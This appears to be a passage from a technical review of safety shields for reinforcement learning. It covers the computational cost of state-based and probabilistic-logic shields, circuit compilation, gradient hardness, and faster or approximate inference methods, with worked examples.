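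Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2025) use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each shield relies on a guarantee that another shield enforces. In a line of lorries, for example, a lorry's shield could assume that the one in front never brakes harder than a certain limit, which the shield of the lorry in front then has to enforce. Each shield needs a model of only two lorries, however long the line is, but the guarantees may rule out manoeuvres that would have been safe.

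### Continuous positions and speeds

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states. One solution is to divide each quantity into intervals, which turns the states into a grid of cells. With 100 intervals each, two quantities give 10,000 cells and six give 10¹², which is why grid-based methods become impractical at around six dimensions. Methods based on Hamilton-Jacobi equations compute safe regions for continuous motion, but the computation they need also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

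Dividing the space into cells also loses precision. An action counts as safe in a cell only if it is safe from every point in that cell. If a car starts somewhere in a one-metre cell and moves half a metre, it may end up in either of two cells, and the shield has to allow for every point in both. This uncertainty can grow with each step, making the shield too cautious. Halving the width of the cells reduces the problem, but with six quantities it multiplies the number of cells by 64. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) developed a shield of this kind for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete events.

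Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025) avoid a fixed grid by using "LTL modulo theories", a logic whose basic facts can be arithmetic statements, such as "speed is above 20". Software for solving arithmetic constraints can determine which statements can be true together. For example, a speed above 20 must also be above 10. The size of the problem then depends on the number of statements instead of the width of a cell. But 20 statements have about a million combinations of truth values, and some kinds of arithmetic have no algorithm that solves every case.

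### One proof for many environments

A theorem prover can replace the whole table of states with a formula. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, extend the method of Fulton and Platzer in this way. In their simplest example, a train at position x with speed v must stop before position e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it makes a decision at least every T seconds. The shield lets it accelerate only if

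x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers before its next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 30 metres per second, with A = B = 4 and T = 1, these distances are 32 and 144.5 metres, so the train may accelerate only if it is at least 176.5 metres from the limit. One proof covers every position, speed and braking rate, so there is no grid to compute.

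The formula becomes too cautious if the designer does not know the track. Suppose a slope may increase the train's acceleration by as much as 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the train accelerates at 7 and brakes at only 1, so the required distance rises to 718 metres. A shield based on tables would need a separate table for every possible slope. Feng and colleagues instead include a bound on the slope in the formula and prove the formula safe for every value of that bound. The shield can then tighten the bound as the train takes measurements, without a new proof.

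The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. For example, if 100 readings have a standard deviation of 1, adding 0.56 to their average gives an upper bound with about a 1 in 100 million chance of being too low. The shield adds up these risks and stops updating the bounds when the total reaches a set limit. Each update must use new readings, because an agent could otherwise pick readings that favour it. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per episode, the total risk over 10,000 episodes is at most 0.001.

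The experiments included two train tasks, a task in which a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night, and a task in which an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft. The table compares the adaptive shield with a fixed one that did not use the measurements.

| Task | Extra time per step | Share of training time | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 2.44 ms | 14.3% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
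| Train on varied tracks | 0.38 ms | 2.5% | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot at a river | 0.53 ms | 3.8% | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 1.02 ms | 7.2% | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Agents with either shield never crashed, while the unshielded agents crashed between about 90 and 990 times during training. But when the researchers raised the risk budget to 0.1 per episode, the agent in one of the train settings crashed 124 times on average during training. Most of the extra time went into processing the measurements, and the programs were unoptimised Python.

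This method replaces computing time with human work. Someone has to write the equations and find a condition that every step preserves. The four tasks required proving 32 statements. The theorem prover could handle 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### When part of the state is hidden

If the shield cannot observe the whole state, it must use a belief, like the shield for the taxiing aircraft. Even a model with a few states can produce infinitely many beliefs, because each observation can lead to new probabilities. These probabilities can encode arbitrarily long strings of symbols, much as the digits of a decimal number can, so a small model can imitate the memory of any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether some policy keeps the risk below a limit forever could therefore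 also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do. The review cites a 2003 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that this kind of planning is undecidable.

Easier versions of the problem are decidable but can still take a great deal of computation. An absolute shield needs only the set of states that the system could be in, not their probabilities. A model with 20 states has about a million such sets, and one with 100 states has about 10³⁰.

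A shield can avoid much of this work by under-approximating the safe actions, allowing only those it can prove safe with a limited search. For example, it could consider only continuations in which the agent reacts to its latest observation and ignores earlier ones. An action is safe if at least one of these continuations is safe. Otherwise the shield blocks it, even though an agent with a longer memory might be able to continue safely. The review reports that such shields exist for non-trivial examples, where they guarantee safety and may also speed up learning.

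## The cost of probabilistic inference over rules

A probabilistic logic shield avoids state explosion because it needs no table of states, but evaluating its rules takes computation. At every decision, it has to compute a probability, such as the probability that accelerating is safe, which may depend on an enormous number of combinations of uncertain facts. The software first has to replace the variables in the rules with actual objects and convert the result into a form it can evaluate quickly. Training takes more computation because the learning algorithm also needs gradients.

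### Grounding the rules

People usually write one general rule about vehicles instead of a separate rule for each one. Grounding replaces the rule's variables with every combination of concrete objects, so a rule with v variables has up to Nᵛ ground instances when there are N objects. The table shows the effect for a car tracking 50 vehicles.

| Accelerating is unsafe if | Variables | Ground instances |
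|---|---|---|
| X is in the car's path | 1 | 50 |
| X may swerve into the path to avoid Y | 2 | 2,500 |
| X may swerve into the path to avoid Y, which is braking for Z | 3 | 125,000 |

These numbers are upper limits because they include cases where a vehicle swerves to avoid itself. If X, Y and Z must all be different, the last number falls to 117,600. Sorting the objects into types can reduce the count much more. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses a rule that an agent should pick up key X if the key has the same colour as door Y and the agent is carrying nothing. With four keys and one door, there are 25 ways to assign objects to X and Y, but only four of them make X a key and Y a door.

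If the truth of each fact is known, checking the rules is fast. For simple rules with a single conclusion each, checking all the ground instances takes time proportional to the total number of conditions in them. The third rule in the table has three conditions per instance, so it requires up to 375,000 checks, which a modern processor can do in milliseconds.

Veronese and colleagues measured the extra training time for an agent that uses rules as advice, not as a shield. Applying the rules at every step lengthened training by 1.3 to 5 per cent. In one task, 10 million steps took 2 hours 54 minutes instead of 2 hours 46, or about 0.05 milliseconds more per step. But they tested only grid worlds with a few objects, so the measurements don't show what happens when Nᵛ is large. They also point out that software can ground fixed rules once, before training starts. The software then doesn't have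 to ground them at each step, but it still has to store the instances and check the ones that apply in the current state.

### Adding up the possible worlds

When facts are uncertain, the shield has to add up the probabilities of every possible world where a formula φ is true, as in the car example. This sum is called the weighted model count, or WMC(φ), because each world is weighted by its probability.

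Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, give the example

(a or b) and (not b or c),

with probabilities 0.5 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.25 for c. To make it concrete, suppose a robot wants to enter a lift. Entering is safe only if the lift is empty (a) or an attendant is present (b), and if an attendant is present, a warning light must be on (c). Three facts have eight combinations, and four of them are safe.

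| Lift empty | Attendant present | Light on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The weights add up to 0.475, so entering the lift is safe with probability 47.5 per cent.

Weighted model counting is #P-complete, so probably no method is fast for every formula. Maene and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Roth that even estimating the count with a guaranteed bound on the relative error is NP-hard in general.

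One exception is a formula that is an "or" of several "and" conditions. An algorithm by Karp and colleagues (1989) can approximate its probability in polynomial time. The car's crash rules in ProbLog have this form, because each rule describes one way to crash. A shield can therefore estimate the probability of a crash and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of avoiding one. But this works only if the list of conditions is reasonably short. When rules build on other rules, listing every way to crash may produce an exponentially long list.

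### Compiling the rules into a circuit

There is a shorter way to get 0.475. If an attendant is present, the only remaining question is whether the light is on. If not, it is whether the lift is empty. The probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475.

Knowledge compilation finds such shortcuts automatically. It rewrites the formula as (b and c) or (not b and a), then replaces each "and" with a multiplication and each "or" with an addition. The result is an arithmetic circuit, a network of sums and products whose inputs are the probabilities of the facts.

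These replacements are valid only if the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. In a decomposable circuit, the parts joined by an "and" share no facts. ProbLog treats facts as independent, so the probability that both parts are true is the product of their probabilities. In a deterministic circuit, the parts joined by an "or" can never be true together, so adding their probabilities counts no case twice.

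The original formula has neither property. Its two halves both contain b, so multiplying their probabilities gives 0.55 × 0.925 = 0.509, which makes the lift look safer than it is. In "a or b", both facts can be true at once, so adding 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.6 instead of the correct 0.55.

The compiled circuit has seven nodes: four inputs, two products and one sum. Evaluating it takes time linear in its size, because each node is visited once. Compilation is much harder. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) note in *KLAY* that it is #P-hard, as expected, since counting is easy once the circuit is compiled.

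However, the software has to compile the rules only once. The circuit's structure depends on the logic and not on the probabilities, so new sensor readings change only its inputs. If the robot's camera raises the probability of an attendant from 0.1 to 0.8, the same circuit gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Over a million decisions, a ten-second compilation adds an average of 0.01 milliseconds per decision.

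The shield doesn't need a separate calculation for each action either. Yang and colleagues give a small example in which the policy stays put with probability 0.2, goes left with 0.6 and goes right with 0.2. There is a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.1. The circuit computes

P(safe) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

The derivative of this sum with respect to an action's probability is that action's safety, which is 1 for staying, 0.2 for left and 0.9 for right. One backward pass through the circuit, like the one used to train a neural network, computes all these derivatives. It takes only a few times as long as evaluating the circuit, however many actions there are.

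### How a circuit becomes too large

A compiler can build a circuit by splitting on one fact after another, as the lift example does with b. Each split leaves two smaller formulas, one for each value of the fact. When several branches lead to the same remaining formula, the compiler stores it once and reuses it. Without much reuse, the circuit can nearly double in size with each additional fact.

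*On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) measures this growth for fixed formulas as the number of objects rises. In one test, going from 4 to 12 objects increased the size of the circuit produced by d4, an established compiler, from 114 to 518,491. With 12 objects, another compiler, c2d, produced a circuit of size 2,450,415, while the best version of the paper's own method produced one of size 144,998, about a seventeenth as large. But even with the best method, adding the twelfth object more than doubled the circuit's size. If that growth rate continued, 30 objects would require a circuit of size roughly 300 billion.

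How the facts are encoded also affects the size. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference* (2026) points out that most compilers accept only true-or-false variables, so anything with more than two values needs an encoding. For example, a ghost's position on a 15 × 15 board could be encoded as 225 variables, one per cell, or as an 8-bit number. The 8-bit number uses fewer variables, but a rule about a single cell then involves all eight bits.

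### Why the number of rules does not set the cost

Yang and colleagues write that the size of the circuit is generally exponential in the number of facts, exclusive choices and rules. Han and colleagues give a similar warning for their own type of circuit, yet they compiled the 5 × 5 Sudoku, with its 125 facts and 782 constraints. If the circuit had doubled in size with every fact, it would have had about 4 × 10³⁷ nodes. Circuit size depends more on which facts the rules share than on the number of rules.

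Take 10,000 rules, each of which forbids one pair of facts from being true together, and suppose that no fact appears in more than one rule. The rules are then independent, so the probability that all of them hold is

(1 − p₁q₁) × (1 − p₂q₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀₀₀₀q₁₀₀₀₀).

There are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible worlds, but the calculation takes only a few tens of thousands of operations.

Consider a single general rule that a stack of crates is unsafe if two neighbouring crates are both overloaded. The stack has 3,600 crates, each with its own probability of being overloaded. If they stand in one row, the shield can process them in order while storing only two probabilities: that the row so far is safe and the latest crate is overloaded, and that the row so far is safe and the latest crate is not overloaded. It updates both at each new crate.

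If the same crates form a wall 60 wide and 60 high, every crate also has neighbours above and below it. A shield that works through the wall column by column has to keep a number for each pattern of overloaded crates in the latest column that doesn't already break the rule, and there are about 4 trillion of these patterns. Yet grounding the rule for this wall gives only 7,080 instances, fewer than the 10,000 rules that were easy. Finding one safe arrangement is trivial, because the wall is safe if no crate is overloaded, but adding up the probabilities of all the safe arrangements is hard.

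Treewidth measures this kind of entanglement. To calculate it, we arrange the facts in overlapping groups and connect the groups in a tree, which is a network without loops. The facts of each ground rule must appear together in at least one group, and the groups that contain a given fact must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

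For the row of crates, the groups can be crates 1 and 2, crates 2 and 3, and so on, so the treewidth is 1. It is also 1 for the 10,000 separate rules. For the wall it is 60. A standard result is that a formula with n facts and treewidth w has a circuit whose size is at most roughly proportional to

n × 2ʷ.

With a small treewidth, the circuit therefore grows only in proportion to the number of facts.

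A large treewidth doesn't always make inference hard. Suppose a car is unsafe if any of 100 independent hazards is present. All 100 facts appear in one rule, so the treewidth is 99, but computing the probability that the car is safe only requires multiplying the probabilities that each hazard is absent.

Chatterji and Acar limit the computation needed to shield several agents by giving each agent its own program, with no facts shared between programs. They still list the computation required for inference in large state and action spaces as a limitation. A joint rule for several agents would link their facts and could make the combined circuit much larger than the separate ones.

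### What each extra step of look-ahead costs

In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured how much more computation their Pacman shield needed as it looked further ahead. To look N steps ahead, the shield needs a sensor for each of the 2N(N + 1) cells from which a ghost could reach the agent within N moves.

The table gives the results, with the increase over the previous row in brackets. Return and violations are on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the earlier experiments.

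| Steps | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | One evaluation | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 (×9.3) | 0.70 s (×2.4) | 0.08 s (×8) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 (×7.7) | 1.70 s (×2.4) | 0.66 s (×8) | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 (×45) | 15.94 s (×9.4) | 27.39 s (×42) | – | – |

Compilation clearly helps, since the circuit covers over a trillion combinations of readings from forty sensors with fewer than 400,000 elements. Evaluation takes a nearly constant time per circuit element, about 70 to 90 microseconds, as expected if evaluation time is linear in circuit size. But linear time doesn't help much when the circuit grows 45-fold in one step. At four steps, a single evaluation takes longer than the compilation.

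The third step of look-ahead prevented fewer collisions than the second, but each made evaluation eight times slower. The two-step scores are the same as those in the earlier one-ghost experiment with perfect sensors, where a score of 1 stood for 7,000 collisions. On that scale, the second step prevented about 1,200 collisions during training and the third about 560. About 4,000 collisions remained even with three steps.

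Training lasted for 600,000 decisions. If each decision needs one evaluation, the evaluations alone would take the following times.

| Steps of look-ahead | Time for 600,000 evaluations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 13 hours |
| 3 | 4.6 days |
| 4 | 190 days |

This may be why there are no return and violation scores for four steps. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether one evaluation covers a single state or a training batch of 512 states. If it covers a batch, going through all 600,000 states once at four steps would take about 9 hours. Their PPO settings go through the data 15 times, which would take 5.6 days, plus the time the agent needs to choose its actions. A processor can do one addition or multiplication in about a nanosecond, so 70 microseconds per circuit element suggests that the measurements include batches, a lot of software overhead or both.

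The distinction matters less for a system that acts in real time, since it can't wait to collect a batch. If the times in the table apply to single decisions, a car that acts ten times a second could use the two-step shield, which takes 0.08 seconds, but not the three-step one. Newer engines such as KLAY evaluate the same circuits far faster, but the circuits still grow with each step.

A shield with an explicit MDP needs much less computation for an extra step than the Pacman circuit does, because it stores the risk of each state and reuses it. The circuit stores no such risks, so it has to combine the readings of every sensor that could matter, and each further step brings in more of them. The experiment also left out the agent's later choices, since the rules assume that it stands still after its first move. Allowing five actions at each of four steps would give 625 action sequences to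 consider. Ascari and colleagues add that future transitions may be cumbersome to specify exactly in a logic program, apart from the sharp increase in the computation needed for inference.

### Gradients are as hard as probabilities

An agent that trains through its shield needs the gradient of the probability of safety, which is how that probability would change if a network's outputs changed. Training might be able to use a rough gradient, but Maene and colleagues prove that approximating the gradient is in general no easier than computing the probability itself.

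Their proof splits the count on one fact x, in the same way as the earlier formula for the effect of a sensor error. Let φ | x be the formula with x set to true, and φ | ¬x the formula with x set to false. The derivative with respect to the probability of x is then

WMC(φ | x) − WMC(φ | ¬x).

In the lift example, the probability of safety is 0.25 if an attendant is present and 0.5 if not, so the derivative for that fact is −0.25. Raising the probability of an attendant by 0.1 lowers the probability of safety by 0.025.

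A derivative is therefore the difference between two weighted model counts. We can also recover a count from a derivative. If we add a new fact t to the formula, making it "φ and t", the count is WMC(φ) when t is true and zero when t is false. The derivative with respect to t is then WMC(φ), so any method for computing exact derivatives can compute exact counts. Computing exact gradients is therefore #P-complete.

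The second theorem is about approximate gradients. An estimate ŷ of a derivative y is an (ε, δ)-approximation if

P(|(y − ŷ) / y| > ε) ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the estimate has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within 10 per cent of the true value. Maene and colleagues prove that computing such an approximation is NP-hard. They use relative error because an estimate with a small absolute error can still be useless. If the true derivative is one billionth, an estimator that always returns zero is off by only one billionth, but the network learns nothing from it.

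A program can draw random worlds, check which ones satisfy the formula, and compare the results with x true and with x false. The number of samples it needs to estimate a count with a given relative accuracy is proportional to 1 / WMC(φ), so sampling is difficult when random worlds rarely satisfy the formula. A driving rule that most situations satisfy needs few samples. But a 5 × 5 Sudoku board filled with random digits from 1 to 5 would obey the row and column rules only about once in 1.8 trillion attempts. Until the program finds a valid board, every sample fails equally, so the samples provide no gradient.

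### Why confident networks make the problem easier

Once a network has learned to read the board well enough to be confident and correct about nearly every fact, most samples will be valid worlds, so a few samples are enough.

To make this precise, Maene and colleagues use implicants. An implicant is a set of true and false facts that guarantees the formula whatever the other facts are. "The lift is empty and there is no attendant" is an implicant in the lift example, because the warning light then makes no difference. The theorem says that sampling can approximate the derivative for x in polynomial time if some implicant π contains x and satisfies

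WMC(π) ≥ WMC(φ | ¬x) + c,

where c depends on the accuracy required. In words, a single explanation that includes x must be clearly more probable than the formula would be if x were false.

Suppose the robot's network is now 99 per cent sure that the lift is empty and 99 per cent sure that there is no attendant. This implicant has probability 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. If the lift were not empty, safety would require both an attendant and the light, which together have a probability of only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Almost every sample with an empty lift is therefore safe and almost every other sample is unsafe, so a few samples are enough to estimate how much it matters whether the lift is empty.

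Maene and colleagues observed the change in a standard test, in which a network learns to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs of four-digit numbers. For example, it receives images of 1720 and 2196 with only the label 3916. They computed the exact gradient throughout training and compared it with a sampled one. The sampled gradient was useless at first but became a faithful approximation after about 700 training steps.

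A further theorem shows that, in the worst case, sampling works in polynomial time only if the network is wrong about at most a fixed number of facts, however large the formula is. If that number were five, the network could be wrong about a quarter of the facts in a formula with 20, but only 0.5% of those in a formula with 1,000. Labelling some of the facts directly helps, but may not be enough for a large formula.

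How much this matters to a shield depends on where its facts come from. Yang and colleagues trained their sensor networks in advance to more than 99 per cent accuracy, so even with 40 sensors there would be fewer than one wrong reading per state on average. NSAM's network has to learn its facts during training, and sampling would be least reliable at the start, but NSAM computes its probabilities exactly with a compiled circuit instead of sampling.

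## Ways to make inference cheaper, and what they do to the guarantee

The four-step Pacman shield took 27 seconds to evaluate its circuit once. Some methods compute the same probability faster, which preserves the shield's guarantee. Others approximate the probability, and the shield then stays safe only if the error makes it more cautious. Designers can also keep the logic program small and get the long-term safety estimate from another source, such as a learned model.

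### Evaluating a circuit one layer at a time

A graphics processor is fast when it can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. Compiled circuits have irregular connections, so most software evaluates them one node at a time. KLAY, the engine by Maene and colleagues, arranges a circuit's nodes into layers by height. The circuit's inputs have height 0, and every other node is one higher than the highest node feeding into it. Nodes of the same height do not depend on each other, so the processor can compute them together. If a node uses a value from more than one layer below, KLAY copies it up through the layers in between, so each layer reads only from the one below.

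In the lift example, the inputs are 0.5 (lift empty), 0.1 (attendant), 0.9 (no attendant) and 0.25 (light on). KLAY stores two lists for the next layer. The first contains the inputs to fetch (0.1, 0.25, 0.9, 0.5), and the second contains the node each input belongs to (1, 1, 2, 2). Multiplying the inputs for each node gives 0.025 for node 1 and 0.45 for node 2, and the last layer adds these to get 0.475.

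The table shows how long one evaluation took for a batch of 128 inputs, including the gradients. The baseline evaluates each node separately.

| Task | Circuit nodes | Baseline, ordinary processor | KLAY, ordinary processor | KLAY, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 17 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.46 ms |
| Paths on a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 | 46 ms | 0.53 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Labels in a hierarchy | 9,730 | 127 ms | 1.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
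| Paths on a 12 × 12 map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 ms | 19 ms | 1.6 ms |

On the largest circuit, KLAY was about 7,200 times as fast as the baseline. The layers contribute more to this speedup than the hardware does, because the baseline took even longer on the graphics processor (18.9 seconds) than on an ordinary processor. KLAY also sped up DeepProbLog, which combines ProbLog with neural networks. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.3 seconds instead of 242.

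None of these tasks involves a shield. The four-step Pacman circuit is about a third of the size of the largest circuit in the table, so KLAY could probably evaluate it in milliseconds. But the fourth step of look-ahead made that circuit 45 times larger, and if each of the next two steps did the same, it would have over 750 million elements. KLAY also does not make compilation any faster. It does the same additions and multiplications, so the guarantee stays the same, apart from rounding.

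### Compiling and checking the circuit on a graphics processor

*XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a company whitepaper, describes an engine that also compiles the rules into a circuit on the graphics processor. A solver then checks the circuit by searching for a world that satisfies the original formula but not the circuit, and then for one that satisfies the circuit but not the formula. If neither exists, the two are equivalent, and XLOG stores the circuit for later use.

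In one set of tests, checking took about 99 per cent of the total time, while compiling took 1.2 to 11.7 milliseconds. On digit addition, the first pass through 512 training images took 71.7 seconds and later passes took 0.25 seconds. Storing the circuit made XLOG train 2.74 times as fast as it did when recompiling on every pass. On five small probabilistic programs, XLOG was 45 to 100 times slower than ProbLog2, the current version of ProbLog, because it compiled and checked a circuit for every query.

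So far, XLOG's main advantage for a shield would be the check, since a compiler error could silently distort every safety probability. When the check succeeds, the guarantee is the same as for any exact circuit, with one less piece of software to trust. The check does not cover the earlier steps, which derive the formula from the rules. Dubrovin and colleagues tested XLOG on digit addition, graph queries and rule learning, not on shields.

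### Searching without building a circuit

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids compilation. Its algorithm fixes one fact at a time and uses a procedure called an oracle to check whether the facts fixed so far settle the answer. If they do, the algorithm counts or discards all the remaining worlds in that branch at once; otherwise, it fixes another fact.

In the lift example, branching on the attendant first splits the calculation as the compiled circuit does. The branch with an attendant and the light on adds 0.025, and the branch with no attendant and an empty lift adds 0.45. The total is again 0.475, but the calculation uses four branches instead of eight worlds. The oracle may return "undecided" any number of times, as long as its definite answers are correct and it can decide every complete world.

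The search can also stop early. Suppose it has finished the branches without an attendant. Worlds with a total probability of 0.45 are safe, and worlds with another 0.45 are unsafe. The remaining 0.1 is undecided, so the probability of safety is between 0.45 and 0.55. A shield that requires 0.4 can already allow the robot to enter, and one that requires 0.6 can block it. Only a shield with a limit between the two bounds has to keep searching.

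Valentin and colleagues tested both versions on adding two handwritten numbers. The table shows the reasoning time per training example, followed by the final accuracy.

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 s, 91% | 0.03 s, 91% | 0.006 s, 91% |
| 3 | timed out | 0.48 s, 87% | 0.03 s, 86% |
| 4 | timed out | 6.1 s, 83% | 0.27 s, 83% |
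| 8 | timed out | timed out | 1.9 s, 72% |

Exact search was 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but each extra digit made it 13 to 16 times slower. Stopping the search too early ruined training. On 4 × 4 Sudoku, a limit of 0.05 seconds per example left the network's accuracy at chance level, while 0.08 seconds gave 88 per cent accuracy.

Valentin and colleagues did not test DPNL in a shield, where it has two disadvantages. It has to repeat the search whenever the sensor readings change, whereas a compiled circuit only needs new inputs. The published algorithm also solves repeated subproblems again instead of reusing their results. It would need more than 10²⁰⁰ branches for the row of 3,600 crates in the previous section, which a circuit handles easily.

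The exact version keeps the full guarantee. The early-stopping version keeps it for a shield with a fixed limit, if the shield uses the lower bound on safety.

### Keeping only the most likely explanations

The k-best method keeps the k most likely explanations of an event and ignores the rest. An explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the event, like the implicants in the previous section. The method works well when a few explanations account for most of the event's probability.

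Suppose accelerating causes a crash if any of four independent hazards is present: a pedestrian (probability 0.10), a car merging from the left (0.08), a car merging from the right (0.06) or ice (0.04). The true probability of staying safe is

0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.747.

With k = 2, the shield uses only the pedestrian and the car on the left, so it calculates 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828. If the limit is 0.8, it allows an action that it should block.

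Dropping explanations of safety causes the opposite error. In the lift example, the most likely explanation of safety, an empty lift and no attendant, has probability 0.45. Keeping only that explanation underestimates P(safe), which is really 0.475, so the robot may wait unnecessarily but does not take a risk that the shield should have blocked. For a shield with a fixed limit, it is therefore safe to underestimate P(safe) or overestimate P(crash), but not the reverse.

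A reweighting shield can lower safety whether its estimates are too high or too low. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions with true safety values of 0.9 and 0.8, so its average safety is 0.85. If the shield uses lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.7, it makes the more dangerous action more likely, and average safety falls to 0.842. The proof that reweighting never lowers safety no longer applies, even though both bounds are cautious.

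The error from k-best has no random component, so repeating the calculation does not reduce it. Valentin and colleagues also point out that k limits the number of explanations kept, not the size of the error. With 1,000 independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.001, keeping 100 gives an estimated crash probability of 9.5 per cent, when the true value is 63 per cent. Finding the best explanations is also NP-hard in general.

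The remaining guarantee is one-sided. If the shield drops only explanations of safety, its estimate is a valid lower bound on the probability of safety. If it drops explanations of a crash, it needs a separate limit on the total probability of everything it left out.

### Sampling worlds

Sampling draws random worlds from the facts' probabilities and counts how many are safe. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, but it varies from one set of samples to the next. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, it is within ε of the true probability with a chance of at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

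m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Sampling needs about 26,500 samples to keep the absolute error within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, however many facts and rules there are. This is consistent with the hardness results in the previous section, which concern relative error, the kind that matters when harm is very rare.

Subtracting ε from the estimate gives a lower bound on safety that is correct with high probability. A shield with a fixed limit can use this bound, but its guarantee must then allow for a small chance of error at every check.

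Gradients are harder to estimate than probabilities. In 2024, Maene and colleagues compared approximate gradients with exact ones on problems from three yearly model-counting competitions and on ROAD-R, a set of logical constraints for recognising objects in driving videos. The table shows the average cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

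| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sampled worlds | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 explanations | timed out | timed out | timed out | 0.69 |
| Treating clauses as independent | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Sampled worlds gave almost no useful information because they rarely satisfied the formula. The version with 100 explanations chose them for their total probability, to avoid picking many that overlap. It timed out on at least one problem from each competition.

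Treating clauses as independent takes little computation and gave fairly good gradients. But it multiplies the probabilities of the individual clauses, the mistake that overstated the lift's safety in the previous section, so a good gradient does not mean the probability is safe to rely on.

### Sampling only the worlds that satisfy the rules

WeightME, which Maene and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoids wasted samples by drawing only worlds that satisfy the formula, in proportion to their probability. For a fact x with probability w, each sample contributes 1/w if x is true and −1/(1 − w) if x is false. The average contribution estimates the derivative of the logarithm of the formula's probability with respect to w.

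In the lift example, an attendant is present in 5.3 per cent of the safe worlds, weighted by probability. With w = 0.1, the average is

0.053 / 0.1 − 0.947 / 0.9 = −0.53.

This agrees with the exact answer, which is the derivative of −0.25 from the previous section divided by 0.475.

WeightME is unbiased if its samples come from the correct distribution. The number of samples it needs does not grow with the size of the formula, as long as conditioning on the formula changes the probability of x by at least some fixed amount. WeightME has low variance when the network's probabilities are near 0.5, but sampling ordinary worlds works better when they are near 0 or 1.

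Drawing the samples is the hard part, because each one requires a solver to find a satisfying world, which is NP-hard in general. The experiments used a fast solver whose samples pass statistical tests but have no proven accuracy. WeightME failed to finish every competition problem within its limit of five minutes per gradient. None of the tested methods that rely on such solvers could fully match the exact compiler, d4, but d4 had no time limit.

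Maene and colleagues also tested whether the faster approximations, which do not search for a satisfying world, could train a formula to be true. None of them succeeded consistently within 10,000 training steps on 33 problems that exact solvers handle easily. For a shield, it therefore makes sense to try exact compilation before approximating.

These experiments did not involve shields. WeightME estimates a gradient, not P(safe), so a shield cannot use it to decide whether an action is allowed. But a shield could use WeightME for training and an exact circuit for decisions. A poor gradient would then lead to a worse policy, but the shield's guarantee in each state would still hold.

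### Learning the safety of longer manoeuvres

Ascari and colleagues avoid a large circuit by learning long-term safety from the output of a one-step shield. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, applies to options, which are short behaviours such as "drive north to the next junction". Let β(s′) be the probability that an option o ends on reaching state s′. Its safety from state s is

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o))],

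where the average E is over the option's next action a and the state s′ that follows. If an option always takes three steps with safety values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, working backwards gives 0.8, then 0.72, then 0.72 for the whole option.

Using this formula directly would require the transition probabilities. Instead, a table or neural network called a safety critic stores an estimate for each state and option. After every step, training moves the estimate towards the expression inside the brackets, using the state that actually followed. The one-step shield has already computed P(safe | s, a), so this update requires no further logical inference. The shield then reweights the options the way Yang and colleagues reweight single actions.

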